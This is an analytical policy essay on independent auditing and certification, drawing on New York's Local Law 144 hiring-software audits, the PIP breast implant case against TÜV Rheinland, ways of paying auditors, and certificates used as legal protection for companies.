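The software industry objects that state schemes are premature. Brundage and colleagues' own paper gives this some support, since it accepts that there are no generally agreed criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough. If a state recognised auditors before anyone agreed on what a good audit was, it could give weak methods official approval. Companies that operate nationally might also have to satisfy different rules in several states.

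But the objection is stronger against compulsory audits than against SB 813, which requires nothing of companies and directs the agency to consult developers, consider existing standards and revise its criteria. The objection is also weaker against rules about conflicts of interest than against technical tests, because we can decide that a developer should not pick its own examiner without knowing the best way to measure a model's hacking ability. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company before the market grows much further, because auditors and their clients will have more to lose from a change once it has grown.

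### Other ways to pay

At present, charities and AI companies provide most of the funding for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, each of which would give auditors a different paymaster to please:

| Who pays | Advantage | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to care about people who are harmed but never make a claim |
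| A fund run by a regulator | A company cannot reward a lenient auditor | The regulator may lack money, expertise or political support |
| Large customers | They want a product that works | An employer's interests can differ from those of applicants |
| A levy on the industry | It spreads the cost and provides a steady income | An industry body might choose auditors its members like |

The researchers find little evidence on how well these alternatives work and do not recommend any of them. The Gujarat experiment is the most relevant test of central payment, but research funders provided the money, so it does not show whether an industry would accept a levy.

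The Gujarat experiment suggests that pooling the money for audits is not enough. If companies could still choose the auditors the fund paid, auditors would compete to please them as before, so the fund or a regulator would have to assign auditors. Random assignment is easier when many audit firms can do the same job, as in Gujarat, than when only two or three understand a specialised risk. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a client works.

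The cost would be modest for large developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53. For a hiring vendor with $2 million in revenue, even the cheapest level 1 audit would cost 15% of revenue. A levy based on revenue could make audits affordable for small vendors, though simpler products should also need cheaper tests.

Accreditation addresses auditors' competence more directly than their independence. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, since an expert on cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, but the proposed programme would cover people who examine frontier models and the companies that develop them.

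They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board can investigate and fine audit firms, but the 2002 law that created it still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

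A regulator could try the Gujarat design on hiring software without waiting for a solution for frontier AI. It could charge vendors a fixed fee, assign laboratories at random, and have a second laboratory repeat one test in five on the same software version and job applications. It would first have to decide which shortlisting or error rates to compare.

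## Whether certification makes anyone accountable

Supporters of certification say that it makes AI companies accountable. By Bovens's definition, somebody must then be able to demand an explanation from a company, judge its conduct and bring about consequences. A certificate does this for the people a product affects only if four premises hold:

| Premise | What it would mean for the hiring software |
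|---|---|
| The criteria cover what affected people care about | The assessment includes age, if older applicants are losing out |
| Somebody would find a breach | An auditor or regulator notices that the software no longer meets the criteria |
| A breach has consequences | The vendor loses the certificate, a contract or a court case |
| The people harmed can invoke the criteria | A rejected applicant can use the breach to get a new decision or compensation |

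The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each premise held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 24%. The premises also affect one another, since fewer breaches come to light if applicants have no way to complain.

### New York's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city have three duties:

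- **Audit:** An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, comparing results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together.
- **Publication:** The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- **Notice:** The employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative, but the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it.

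The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the audit has no pass mark. An employer whose software selected women at half the rate of men would comply by publishing that result, although it might then face a claim under other discrimination laws.

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer:

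| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The figures cannot show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Suppose two employers use the same ranking software. One gives its score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, but outsiders can't tell which employer that is because they can't see the weights.

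An employer without a published audit might also use no such software, never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have had an audit and not published the result. The researchers call this "null compliance," in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether any of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

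Employers also have a motive not to publish poor audit results, which could help an applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case that might cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. *Null Compliance* mentions an employer that took down a report with impact ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, in two categories. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. Selective publication could explain this, but the study could not prove it.

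### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

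Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure in the student study, because that study counted individual ratios and one audit can contain a dozen or more. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

Many results were less informative than they looked. For software that scores applicants, the law requires reporting the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers can set the cut-off wherever they like. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 480 women and 520 men score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, 70 women and 130 men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.54.

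Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects half of the men and 40 of the 100 women whose sex is on record. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is then 0.8. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the software rejected, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.2.

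Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

A few audits were barely based on real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real applications, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so nothing could be learned about the software from the results. Another auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

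The rules leave auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that the city's worked example appears to combine different jobs in one calculation, which can hide a gap in any one of them.

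### Enforcement, and what the law achieved

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes two tests behind that verdict. The comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also re-examined the published audits of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, whereas the department's own review of those companies had found one.

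The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. The re-examination is good evidence that the department missed problems at companies it had checked, but it does not show how many other employers were breaking the law, because all 32 companies had published something.

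Defenders of the law can point to some results. *Null Compliance* credits it with creating a market for auditors and increasing public information about hiring software. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, though it may have done so to avoid the audit rather than to protect applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, treat the law as a useful minimum and want other cities and states to pass improved versions. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits and would benefit from more such laws. However, they also criticise the tests this one requires.

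Publishing the audits also let researchers find faults in them. Without the law, nobody outside the companies would have seen most of these figures. But neither study could establish whether the law had reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell, because they don't know which employers use the software or what the unpublished audits found. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) judged that the law appeared too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

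### The PIP breast implants

Local Law 144 requires an audit but no outside approval of the software. Medical devices provide better evidence of what happens when a certifier approves a dangerous product. Before the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) could sell its silicone breast implants in Europe, a notified body had to approve its quality system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, which approved the system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, TÜV also certified the design of the implants, based on a file that named an approved medical gel.

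From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the regulations. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after an abnormal number of implants had ruptured, and the company went into liquidation that month. PIP had sold nearly a million implants worldwide, and an estimated 400,000 people were victims, mostly in Latin America. Its founder was later sentenced to four years in prison.

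With PIP bankrupt, many women sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and claimed €40,000 from TÜV in Germany. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German judges asked the EU's highest court what European law required, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) gave an answer with something for each side:

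- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations.
- The purpose of its work is to protect the people who end up using the device.
- National law decides whether those people can claim compensation. It must not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

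In France, a court in Toulon had already held TÜV responsible in 2013, and TÜV paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* reported that an appeal court found no fault in 2015 and dismissed the claims, so the women had to repay the money. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018. Appeal courts then disagreed with one another in 2021.

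The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) settled that TÜV was at fault. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. It had hidden its purchases of the industrial gel but had not falsified its records of the approved one. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, so they could have noticed the discrepancy. The court agreed that the discrepancy was an obvious warning sign that required an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming.

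TÜV had argued that the comparison was very difficult because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant, and an auditor would have had to separate them and allow for stocks from earlier years. TÜV also said that, until late 2009, reported ruptures were no more common for PIP's implants than for other manufacturers'. These are fair points about routine audits, which rely on samples, but they are less convincing for a year in which purchases of the main ingredient fell to zero.

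In a second ruling that day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation criticised how TÜV's French subsidiary handled the problems it did find. Its auditors noted significant and recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling, but played them down, recommended keeping the certificate and grew closer to PIP over time. The court also held that women outside the EU could claim, because the CE mark inspires trust there too, and that patients could be compensated for anxiety.

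The amount of compensation remained undecided. One appeal court had made TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. Another had set the start date at September 2006, well after the 2004 warning sign. The Cour de cassation rejected both dates and sent the cases to an appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, list two further French rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable.

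TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that criminal courts recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. Both statements are compatible with the rulings against it, since a company can be deceived and still have ignored a warning sign. The EU has since changed its medical device rules, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

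### The weakest premise

Certification failed at different points in the two cases. PIP's implants had to contain an approved gel, a criterion that patients care about and anyone with a laboratory can check. The breach went unnoticed for more than seven years because the certifier checked the wrong things, or checked the right things too casually. Its discovery had consequences, and patients could also invoke the rules in court, although 13 years later thousands of them were still waiting for individual medical assessments.

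Local Law 144 is weak on every premise. Its audits leave out age and disability, so they would have missed iTutorGroup's automatic rejection of older applicants, which led to the first American settlement over biased hiring software. The department overlooked most of the potential problems in the reports it reviewed, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025. Applicants can complain to the city, but the law does not give them a right to sue.

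The weakest premise for AI certificates in general is that people who are harmed can invoke the criteria. Auditors sometimes find faults, and certifiers can withdraw certificates, though they seldom do. But a voluntary certificate is usually an arrangement between a vendor and a certifier. An applicant rejected by a certified system is not a party to that arrangement and may not know that software was involved.

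Anyone who does sue needs evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) sorts disputes about automated decisions by how much the people affected could find out. The US employment regulator had full access to the evidence against iTutorGroup and obtained $365,000. Uber drivers who challenged the automated deactivation of their accounts had no access, and their claim failed. The comparison at most suggests that access affects outcomes, because an arbitration clause kept the drivers' case out of court. A certificate could help people affected by such decisions if it came with a right to see the test results, but AI certification schemes keep most of their evidence confidential.

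It can also be unclear whom to sue. Local Law 144 puts the duties on the employer, who typically rents the software from a vendor and cannot see how it works. The employer can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the employer's settings, and both can blame the auditor. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues from a literature review and 27 interviews that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible. Accountability is more achievable for hiring software, because each step involves an identifiable company and a law could assign responsibility among them.

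Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. Employers must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and must not use it in a way that discriminates. People can bring complaints under the act themselves. An applicant still has to find evidence, but doesn't depend on an auditor having chosen the right criteria.

### Certificates as a legal shield

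Certification can also make a company less accountable if it protects the company in court. An early draft of SB 813, California's law on independent AI auditors, would have provided such protection. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), private organisations would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developers of certified models had taken reasonable care.

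Supporters of such legal protection argue that it would give careful companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme they might otherwise ignore. Companies that had done everything experts asked of them could also be confident that a court would not judge them with hindsight. In New York, which offers no such protection, employers that publish an unfavourable audit may be giving their opponents evidence, so their lawyers may advise them not to publish.

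The objection is that the protection weakens the penalty that makes companies careful. Suppose the hiring vendor knows of a flaw that would cost $200,000 to fix. Without a certificate, it faces a 10% chance of having to pay $3 million in damages, an average cost of $300,000, so it fixes the flaw. A $50,000 certificate lowers the chance to 2% and the average cost of damages to $60,000. If the certifier misses the flaw, buying the certificate and leaving the flaw in place costs the vendor an average of $110,000, which is $90,000 less than fixing it.

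Legal protection for certified vendors does no harm if the certifier would catch the flaw, because the vendor would have to fix it anyway. The protection is therefore justified only to the extent that the certifier's test is reliable. It should also cover only what was tested. A certificate based on whether a model could help someone build a weapon should not count in a discrimination case, because that test does not show whether the model discriminates against older applicants.

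The effect would also depend on how hard the presumption was to overturn. People who sue for negligence generally have to prove carelessness already, so a presumption that any contrary evidence could defeat would change little. But if overturning it took strong evidence, most claims by people who cannot see the developer's internal tests could fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

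The case against a presumption is stronger for now, because vendors can choose their certifiers and there are few agreed tests for AI. A court could instead treat a certificate as one piece of evidence, and give it no weight if the company had misled the certifier or changed the product. Companies would gain less from certification this way, but buyers can give them another reason to seek it by requiring certificates in their contracts. New York would still have its problem with unpublished audits, which the city could address more directly by requiring employers to send it every audit, good or bad, than by protecting them from lawsuits.

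### Rituals of comfort

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued more generally in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want, and everyone feels reassured whether or not the audit has revealed anything. When a scandal shows that an audit failed, people usually respond by demanding more audits.

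Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "audit washing" for the concern that audits can make a company look better than it is. TÜV's auditors visited PIP year after year, and the factory's staff cleared away the industrial gel before they came. In New York, one vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not state how many applicants were in each group.

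But the criticism does not apply to every audit. The reform in Gujarat made audits more accurate and reduced pollution. Audits can therefore change behaviour if their design makes an unwelcome result possible. People who defend certification propose several ways to achieve this, which existing schemes have adopted to different degrees:

| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, for hiring software | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd |
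|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | No; employers post their own audits | Yes, an EU database | No complete one, but certifiers must confirm a certificate's status on request | Yes, of certified products |
| Complaints | To the city | To a market surveillance authority | To the certifier | The accountability criteria include users' ability to object to the company |
| Withdrawal | No certificate to withdraw; using a tool without a recent audit is illegal | Authorities can order a product off the market | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate | Certificates expire; no published count of withdrawals |
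| Incident reporting | No | Serious incidents, to the authorities | A plan for telling users, unless the company justifies leaving it out | Records of past incidents, for the assessor |
| Liability of the assessor | No special rule | No outside assessor | Certifiers must be able to cover their liabilities; contracts and national law decide who can claim | Contracts and national law |

The Swiss Digital Trust Label also has a public register. The AI Act offers applicants the most, at least in principle. Once its rules for hiring software apply, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a public authority, and rejected applicants can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. The act does not give them compensation, so they will have to seek it under other laws.

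Public registers let buyers check that a certificate is real. They would reveal more about the certifier if they also listed refusals, suspensions and withdrawals. A central register in New York would have saved researchers hundreds of hours and prevented employers from quietly replacing old results.

Complaint rights can reveal problems that a yearly visit misses, but only if people know they have something to complain about. Unlike a patient who can feel a ruptured implant, a rejected applicant cannot tell that the software ranks everyone over 55 lower. A certifier should therefore also look for patterns in the results of people who never complain.

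Losing a certificate is a serious threat to a company whose customers require it, but withdrawal often comes too late. TÜV suspended PIP's certificates only after the French authorities had uncovered the fraud, and TRUSTe hardly ever revoked a certificate. Certifiers have a reason to hesitate, because withdrawing a certificate can lose them a paying client.

Incident reporting works best for sudden, visible harm, such as an injury from a machine. Discrimination in hiring usually becomes visible only when someone examines thousands of decisions together. A scheme could define a large, persistent gap in shortlisting rates between groups as an incident, which would require employers to check for one.

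Certifier liability gives the assessor a financial reason to be thorough and gives victims someone to sue if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. TÜV's lawyer complained that women with PIP breast implants were pursuing the certifier because PIP, which had committed the fraud, no longer existed. The French courts avoided the unfairness of making certifiers pay for every fraud they miss by requiring proof of the certifier's own fault. Liability could still raise fees and drive small certifiers out of a market that already has few certifiers. Capping damages or requiring insurance would reduce that risk, and insurers would have their own reasons to check how carefully a certifier works.
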